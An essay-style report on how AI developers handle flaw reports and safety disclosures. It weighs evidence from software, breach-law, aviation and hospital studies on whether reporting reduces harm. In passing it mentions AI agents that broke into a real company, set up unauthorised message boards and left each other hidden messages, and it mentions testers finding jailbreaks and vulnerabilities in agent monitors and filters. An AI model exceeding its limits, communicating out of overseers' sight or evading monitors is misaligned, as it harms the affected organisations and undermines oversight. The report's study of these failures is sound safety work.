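On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. Some of the work had involved an outside organisation that evaluates models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had all recently written about AI safety in public. In September, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

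Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI, and the researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals had made staff more afraid to disagree. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but gave no further detail.

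Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and an employee can breach confidentiality with good motives. Even so, the dispute could damage later investigations by making employees reluctant to talk. A company that invites investigators should tell its staff in writing what they may share, and promise not to discipline anyone who stays within those limits.

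Some employees speak publicly when they leave. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI dropped the requirement after a former employee refused to sign and the practice became public.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that objections from staff can change a company's behaviour faster than legislation can, because companies worry that employees will decide they are working for the wrong side and leave. This is plausible where companies compete hard for researchers, but staff who are easy to replace have little of this power. Staff may also see only part of a decision, and a public resignation usually comes too late to stop a particular test.

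### What developers publish

Most outsiders have no contact with these employees and depend on the documents a developer publishes.

| Document | When it appears | What a finder or investigator can use |
|---|---|---|
| System card | At a model's release, sometimes with later corrections | Test results, known limits and safeguards |
| Safety framework | When the developer revises it; California requires a yearly review | Danger thresholds and promised responses |
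| Risk report | From time to time, not always with a new model | The developer's view of the danger from its current models |
| Transparency report under SB 53 | With each new frontier model | Intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer |
| Incident report | After an incident, often with updates | A timeline, causes and promised repairs |

**System cards.** A finder can compare a model's behaviour with its system card, as in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. An AI developer publishes the card before most users have tried the model, so it cannot include the flaws those users will find. A software vendor, by contrast, writes an advisory after learning of a defect.

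The tests behind the card may also miss serious problems. Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment as severe as the July break-ins revealed. The company had described the two underlying tendencies, biased reasoning and recklessness, in earlier system cards, but a careful reader could not have known from them that these tendencies would lead a model to attack a real company. Anthropic has since added a test in which the task has no legitimate solution.

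*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers have adopted system cards unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. Developers could make the cards much more useful by adding a dated list of flaws found since release, with the affected versions and the status of each fix, similar to a software company's page of advisories.

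In a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a developer describes the capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them. An investigator can compare these promises with what the staff did, but only if the promises are specific. Singer and colleagues list how much detail a framework should contain as one of the main choices California has to make. Frameworks deal mostly with catastrophic risks, so they are of little use to someone reporting biased references or bad medical advice.

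Anthropic also publishes goals for improving its safety work in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which covers security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company warns that many of the goals will need large efforts across several departments. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic has met a goal if the goal has a date and a definite result.

A risk report can include problems that no finder could have discovered. Anthropic disclosed in one that it had run 133 million chats with contractors without its biological weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company published a critique of the report by Claude, which called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Claude also wrote that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had removed every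 detail of an incident that would have been among the most informative about the model's alignment.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. Few companies would print such criticism of their own report. Still, Anthropic published the section despite agreeing that this objection applied to it, and readers still know nothing about the missing incident. Claude thought Anthropic could have described the incident in general terms, which seems reasonable given how much detail OpenAI published about the Hugging Face attack.

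Under SB 53, developers can put the information required for a **transparency report** in the system card, so the two may be the same document. Some companies also use "transparency report" for regular statistics on matters such as banned accounts and government requests for data. These statistics show how often a company acts against its users, but not how it handles reports about its models.

**Incident reports.** An incident report is the closest of these documents to a software advisory because the developer writes it in response to a particular failure. It also gives politicians and journalists something to question. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US House, notes that Anthropic began its search for break-ins two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would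 ever have caught the break-ins. That is a fair inference from the dates, although Anthropic has since added monitors that act during a test. Incident reports usually leave out near-misses, so they are a poor guide to how often controls fail.

### Models that are never released

The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no system card for a finder to consult, because developers write cards for products. Charnock and colleagues propose filling this gap with disclosures about models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models, even if the public can also use those models.

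Their list covers capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Because some of the information would be sensitive or hard to compile, they would start with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to them?
- What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

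The answer to the first question would be the most useful after an incident. If OpenAI had published its plan for responding to agents that set up unauthorised message boards, investigators could have compared the plan with what staff did on 27 June. The answer to the fourth would show whether a developer has enough reviewers for the amount of code its models write, which a headcount cannot show.

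Charnock and colleagues considered adding these answers to system cards but prefer a separate report, because internal work continues between releases. A developer would publish one every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state keeps the summaries confidential.

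The paper is a proposal and does not measure how much developers disclose now. It also leaves out how much staff time the reports would take and who in a company should write them. If the same people had to investigate incidents, triage flaws and answer these questions every quarter, the new reports could add to the backlog.

### Accountability and paperwork

Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later use their written statements against them. SB 53 partly supports this argument, since it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Publication may also encourage competition. If one developer describes good monitoring, customers and employees can ask another why it has none.

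However, the record is useful only if the company is willing to be specific, because a promise to take "appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They also cite a warning from METR that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely.

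Some of the best evidence in their paper concerns access more than publication. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found jailbreaks after Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public versions of their filters. The developers used those findings to improve their safeguards. The testers might have learned where to look from a published description of the safeguards, but they needed access to test them.

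David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches before he resigned in late 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI was not taking the care he thought necessary as it hurried from one launch to the next, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he wants AI companies to use more of the safety expertise from other fields, and to develop better ways of ensuring that models behave well unobserved before they build much more capable ones.

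Robinson's essay is one person's judgment, and OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had in fact cancelled the release of a model that often ignored instructions. But Robinson's account suggests that a company can produce a safety report for every launch and still not convince the person responsible for those reports that it is being careful enough.

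Transparency scores have a similar limitation. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, awards points for information that companies disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

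A developer with a low score gives outsiders less information, so the index is useful for embarrassing secretive companies. But a company can earn points for describing its training data and still take months to answer a flaw report. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also grades safety practices in its AI Safety Index. It gave no company better than a C+ in December 2025, though its reviewers rely largely on what companies publish or tell them.

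Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would set benchmarks for these promises and could open by early 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. The three companies planning the authority had not decided whether it would test models itself. If it only reads documents, it will have the same difficulty as the indices in finding out whether a developer keeps its promises. To find out, its staff would need to see the alerts, the backlog of reports and the decisions to let a run continue.

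## Evidence on whether reporting and disclosure reduce harm

A developer could employ more safety staff, publish more documents and receive more reports without making anyone safer. To find out whether these efforts work, researchers need to measure four outcomes separately:

- More reports: people tell the developer about flaws it did not know it had.
- Faster fixes: less time passes between the report and the repair.
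- Fewer repeated failures: the same flaw, or a close relative, returns less often.
- Less harm: fewer people lose money, privacy, health or life.

More reports do not necessarily lead to more fixes, and more fixes do not necessarily reduce harm. A bounty may attract hundreds of reports that nobody has time to act on, and a vendor may release a patch that few customers install. Most studies of software measure reports and fixes because companies record them, while harm is much harder to count.

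### Paying for reports

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bug bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Outside participants found about 28% of the vulnerabilities patched in Chrome and 24% of those patched in Firefox. Each programme cost a little under $600,000, which the researchers estimated was less than the cost of employing experts to find the same number of vulnerabilities.

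The study could not show how many of these people would have reported their discoveries without payment. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne data to estimate that a 10% increase in payments brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports, so money is not the main motive for many finders. They also found that programmes receive fewer valid reports as they age, perhaps because people have already found the easy bugs.

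Neither study measured attacks on users. A bounty might prevent many attacks if criminals would otherwise have found the reported flaws, or very few if they would not have.

### Publication and the speed of repairs

There is fairly good evidence that publishing a vulnerability makes vendors patch it sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which hosted the Bugtraq mailing list, to compare how quickly vendors patched vulnerabilities that were already public and those that were still secret.

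The conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch on a particular day while the flaw was secret would have about a 2.4% chance once the flaw was public. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days in that version and by about 35 days in the journal version. Vendors also responded more slowly to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not handled, which suggests that a coordination centre is useful.

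However, the study did not randomize which vulnerabilities were published. A finder might publish at once because the flaw is simple, and a simple flaw may also be quick to patch. The researchers controlled for severity and vendor type, but could not control for everything that influenced the finder's choice. They also measured only when a patch came out, not whether it worked or who installed it.

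Project Zero's figures are consistent with this result. In 2022, the team reviewed its own reports and found that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a vulnerability in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Better engineering or a different mix of bugs could also explain part of the improvement.

A randomised experiment gives better evidence about the effect of warning the people who have to install a patch. About three weeks after the Heartbleed bug became public, when newspapers all over the world had already covered it, Durumeric and colleagues looked for servers that were still vulnerable. They emailed the operators of a randomly chosen half and left the rest until later. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that 39.5% of the first group patched in just over a week, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed.

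### Publication and attacks

Publication also informs attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied this in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* using 14 honeypots, which are computers set up only to record attacks. They monitored the machines for nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched the traffic to 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities.

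The researchers analysed the data in three ways. The table gives the estimated change in attacks per computer per day.

| Method | Publishing a secret vulnerability | Patching a published one |
|---|---|---|
| Compare changes from one period to the next | 0.74 more | 0.48 fewer |
| Allow for fixed differences between vulnerabilities | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
| Also allow for time since publication and patching | A sharp rise, then a gradual fall | About 31 fewer |

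The results from all three methods suggest that publication increases attacks, but they differ on whether a patch reduces them. The estimate of 31 fewer attacks is hard to believe because published vulnerabilities without a patch attracted an average of only 0.45 attacks per computer per day.

The first row also seems to contain a mistake. Attacks on published vulnerabilities fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, but the paper's table lists this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the effect of publication from 0.74 to about 0.25 attacks a day and almost eliminates the effect of patching.

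The sample was small too, since attackers tried only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities. Honeypots miss attacks aimed at a particular company, and the researchers counted attempts, not losses. Their most useful finding may be that the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but only 16 days if a patch came out at the same time. Attackers seem to have learned from the patches, and Project Zero now says they do this with the help of language models.

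*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared full disclosure with limited disclosure. Under full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. A course summary from Temple University adds that the total volume of attacks did not change, because attackers were busier at first and then lost interest sooner. Full disclosure might therefore help users who patch quickly, but it would expose slower users to more attacks before they patched.

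### Whether old flaws run out

Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that fixing a few vulnerabilities would hardly help if software contained an almost endless supply of them. He found little evidence that discovering vulnerabilities improved software, and concluded that disclosing them was not worthwhile.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine*, a study of the OpenBSD operating system. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, 62% of which had been there since the start of the study. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent over time, which would be expected if fewer were left to find. But OpenBSD's developers are unusually focused on security, so the result may not apply to other products.

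Flaws also return in slightly different forms. Project Zero reported that attackers exploited at least 18 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2022 before vendors knew about them. At least nine were variants of vulnerabilities that vendors had already patched. Many of those attacks would have been harder if the earlier patches had fixed the underlying cause. A study that measured only how quickly vendors released patches would have counted some of those incomplete patches as successes.

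### Breach laws and identity theft

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of a reporting law on harm. American states adopted breach notification laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that had a law and states that did not yet have one. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

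The laws could have worked in two ways. People who receive a notice can watch their accounts or ask credit agencies to block new loans, and companies may protect data better to avoid sending embarrassing notices. The study could not separate these effects. An earlier version with fewer years of data found a smaller reduction that could have been due to chance.

The number of complaints is also an imperfect measure of theft, because people who have just received a breach notice may be more likely to notice a strange bank charge and complain about it. If so, the laws increased the share of thefts that people reported, and the true reduction was larger than 6.1%. Still, this is the only study described here that connects a duty to report incidents with an estimate of harm across a whole country.

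### Reporting in aviation and hospitals

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The crash helped persuade the US government to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to their regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports and sends alerts about the hazards they describe.

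Flying has become much safer since then, but airlines also gained better engines, collision warnings and training, and nobody has isolated the effect of the reporting system. NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem does not show how common it is. The United and TWA case shows why near-misses deserve attention, but not how many crashes the system has prevented. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely used system for collecting near-misses.

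Evidence from hospitals is more discouraging. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three ways to detect harm to patients. Trained reviewers found 354 cases of harm in 795 patient records, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four.

The inspector general of the US health department estimated a higher but still poor rate in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012): hospital staff reported 14% of the harm suffered by Medicare patients. Hospitals made few changes to their policies or practices in response to those reports.

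Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* and found some evidence that reporting improved the way hospitals worked, but little evidence that patients fared better. Few of the studies were designed to detect a change in patients' health, so the review doesn't prove that reporting is useless. But it is a good reason not to judge an AI reporting system by the number of reports it receives.

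### When a rising count hides an improvement

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents one year and people report 10% of them, so a database records 100. The next year, a new law and a simpler form raise the reporting rate to 20%, while better safeguards reduce the number of incidents to 700. The database now records 140 incidents, an increase of 40%, even though actual incidents have fallen by 30%.

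The calculation is

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share reported

so nobody can tell from the recorded number alone which of the other two has changed. The error can also run the other way. If actual incidents rose from 1,000 to 1,400 but employees became afraid to speak and the share reported fell from 10% to 5%, the database would record a drop from 100 to 70.

One remedy is to count incidents without relying on voluntary reports. In the first example, an auditor could check a random tenth of the developer's records each year and would expect to find about 100 incidents in the first year and 70 in the second. About ten of the first year's incidents and 14 of the second's would also be in the database. The auditor could then see that the reporting rate had doubled from 10% to 20% and that safety had improved.

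This works only if the developer's records contain the incidents and the auditor can recognise them. A transcript may show that a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice but not whether the person followed it.

Something similar may have happened in 2026. Anthropic began looking for break-ins by its models only after OpenAI disclosed one, so the announcements between July and October partly reflect a more thorough search. They can't be used to measure how much more often agents were exceeding their limits.

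The amount of use also matters. If the number of incidents doubles while people use AI agents ten times as much, the risk per use has fallen by 80%. But total harm has still doubled, which may be what matters to a hospital or a police force.

### What AI incident databases can show

A public incident database is good evidence that a kind of harm can happen and of how it happens. The AI Incident Database had about 1,200 incidents by October 2025, drawn from 5,300 reports. Someone designing a legal chatbot can learn from it that lawyers have relied on invented cases. Incident databases are much less reliable as a measure of whether AI is becoming safer.

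*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The study compared these reports, month by month from January 2019 to February 2025, with the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on press coverage.

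The database recorded at most four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months in either direction did not produce a statistically significant correlation.

They also used each source to sort the months into six phases, similar to the stages of an epidemic, ranging from no known incidents, through rapid growth, to rare incidents under control. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

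The test has some flaws. Its stated length is 85 months, but its dates span only 74. The database also includes a few crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas that had a human supervising. Journalists have little reason to cover minor crashes, so the database may still capture most of the serious ones. Even so, a regulator could not have used it to track the monthly number of collisions.

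Abraham and colleagues then divided the number of incidents in the database by the distance driven. The number of incidents stayed roughly level from late 2020 to late 2024, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall. They conclude that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than greater danger. That is plausible, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the rate may not have fallen.

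They suggest that experts could interpret such data better than a formula can. Using the database and their own knowledge of the industry, they identified the arrival of Waymo's cars in California and the later arrival and withdrawal of Cruise's. But they had already analysed the official collision record, and they did not ask an independent panel to try. A fair test would give the database to experts who had not seen the official figures.

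### Deepfakes and the effect of policies

No official record exists for deepfakes, which are fake images, audio and video made with AI. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025. They used the popularity of eight GitHub projects to estimate how widely people used deepfake tools, and Google searches to adjust for changes in public attention.

They found a lasting increase in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. They connect it with the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared on GitHub in 2023. The increase persisted when they changed their model's assumptions, which makes a statistical accident less likely. But the measure of use is still poor, because someone can star a project on GitHub without using it, and a fraudster can use a commercial service that is not on GitHub.

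The same paper comes closer than the other AI work to measuring the effect of a policy. Estimated deepfake risk fell sharply after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020. Broader measures, including the EU AI Act and the international Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, had no measurable benefit. The researchers think platforms can reduce deepfakes because they control a point that many deepfakes pass through.

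This theory is reasonable, but recorded deepfake incidents were close to zero before 2023, so a few cases could have changed the result for 2020. A declaration by governments may also take years to have any effect. TikTok's policy was not a reporting rule, so even a reliable result would not show that reporting works.

People are eager to draw firm conclusions from this kind of data. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database said in a blog post that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline described the post as a study that had found fraud "on an industrial scale".

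### Missing evidence on AI reporting

None of the AI studies discussed above links flaw reporting, the number of safety staff or the publication of safety documents to fewer incidents, and no such study appears to exist. Sidhu and colleagues describe research on the causes of AI incidents, the kinds of harm and how companies respond, but they cite nothing that compares harm before and after a reporting system began. They also warn that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk.

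Ziosi and colleagues left recording and reporting out of their review of risk management to keep its scope manageable. The reporting laws are too new to have much of a track record, and the companies hold most of the data.

There are still good reasons to report a dangerous flaw. A developer cannot deliberately repair something it doesn't know about, and blocking a working jailbreak that an outsider found is a real improvement. It is unclear whether a whole system of reporting prevents enough harm to justify the resources it requires, and which parts do the most good.

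### How far the software results apply

The finding that publicity makes vendors act faster probably applies to AI developers, because they also care about their customers and reputations. Developers of hosted models also don't have to wait for customers to install a fix.

The benefit of publication is less certain for AI models because the software studies concern flaws that a patch can remove, while fixing a model often only makes an attack less likely to work. Suppose attackers try a little-known jailbreak 100 times a day and succeed 90 times. A finder sets a deadline for publishing it, and the developer responds with a filter that cuts the success rate from 90% to 5%. After the finder publishes the jailbreak, attempts rise to 1,000 a day but only 50 succeed, so the deadline has reduced the harm.

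If publication instead attracts 3,000 attempts a day, 150 succeed and harm increases. The break-even point is 1,800 attempts a day. If the patch were complete, no attempts would succeed. With an incomplete patch, keeping the prompt secret after the repair would reduce harm more than publishing it, to about five successes a day, as long as nobody else discovered it. The threat of publication may therefore reduce harm more than publication itself, but developers would soon ignore a threat that finders never carried out.

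The Heartbleed experiment applies more clearly to companies that build products on someone else's model. A direct warning would probably prompt them to restrict a vulnerable assistant, as warnings in the experiment prompted server operators to install the patch. A direct warning would also help an organisation whose systems an AI agent has entered.

Aviation is a better comparison for incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions, because other developers may be running similar agents with similar tools. A developer that learned of agents leaving each other messages in a package store could check its own store the same day. Nobody has measured how often such warnings prevent a second incident, but they take little effort to send.

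### Studies that could measure the effect

Researchers could compare failures before and after a reporting law takes effect, as New York's will on 1 January 2027. An outside laboratory could collect flaws that developers repaired in the two years around that date, test each one on every later version of the model, and record what share returned within six months.

The laboratory would need the original prompts, the date and success rate of each repair, access to later versions, and a rule for deciding when two failures are the same. Because the laboratory would run the tests itself, a change in people's willingness to report would affect which flaws entered the study but not whether the laboratory noticed if they returned.

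If 20% of repaired flaws returned before the law and 10% after it, the study would need about 200 flaws from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Large bounty programmes might supply that many. Serious incidents are too rare for this method, since a fall from ten in one year to seven in the next could easily be chance.

The harder problem is finding a comparison group. Romanosky and his colleagues could compare states because each state's law covered its own residents and had its own starting date. An AI developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so a New York law may also change its behaviour in Texas. Researchers could instead compare developers covered by the law with those just too small to be covered, or failures that must be reported with those that need not be. Both comparisons would be imperfect, but they would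 help separate the effect of the law from the general improvement in safeguards.

A coordination centre could run a cleaner test of deadlines by taking several hundred low-risk flaws, such as chatbots that reveal the answers to a game, and randomly giving developers 30 days to repair half of them and 60 days to repair the rest. For each flaw, it would need the dates of the report and repair, an independent test of the repair, and the number of later attempts to exploit the flaw in the developer's logs. The test should exclude flaws that could help someone build a weapon, so the results might not apply to the most dangerous cases.

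Other questions need different comparisons:

| Question | Possible test | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do more triage staff prevent harm? | Add staff to some teams several months before others, and slip realistic test reports into every queue | Arrival and reply times, missed reports, later misuse of waiting flaws |
| Do published lists of known flaws help? | Send the list to a random half of business customers first | Changes to customers' settings, failures in their products |
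| Do warnings between developers prevent repeats? | Stagger low-risk warnings and check for the same weakness before and after each one | Dates of warnings, configuration records, results of independent tests |

Comparing companies' transparency scores with their incident counts would be easier but much less informative, because a company that publishes more may also search harder for incidents and admit to more of them. It could therefore look less safe than a secretive competitor.

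To measure harm directly, researchers need a count of actual incidents and the total number of agent runs or conversations. Abraham and colleagues suggest checking public data against companies' internal incident records, insurance settlements and audits. Random samples of transcripts would help measure common failures but not rare ones. If one run in 100,000 leads to a serious incident, a random sample of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing none. A developer could instead have automated monitors check every run, then have outside reviewers examine all the flagged runs and a large random sample of the rest. The sample would show whether the monitors were missing common problems, though both the monitors and the sample could still miss a very rare failure.
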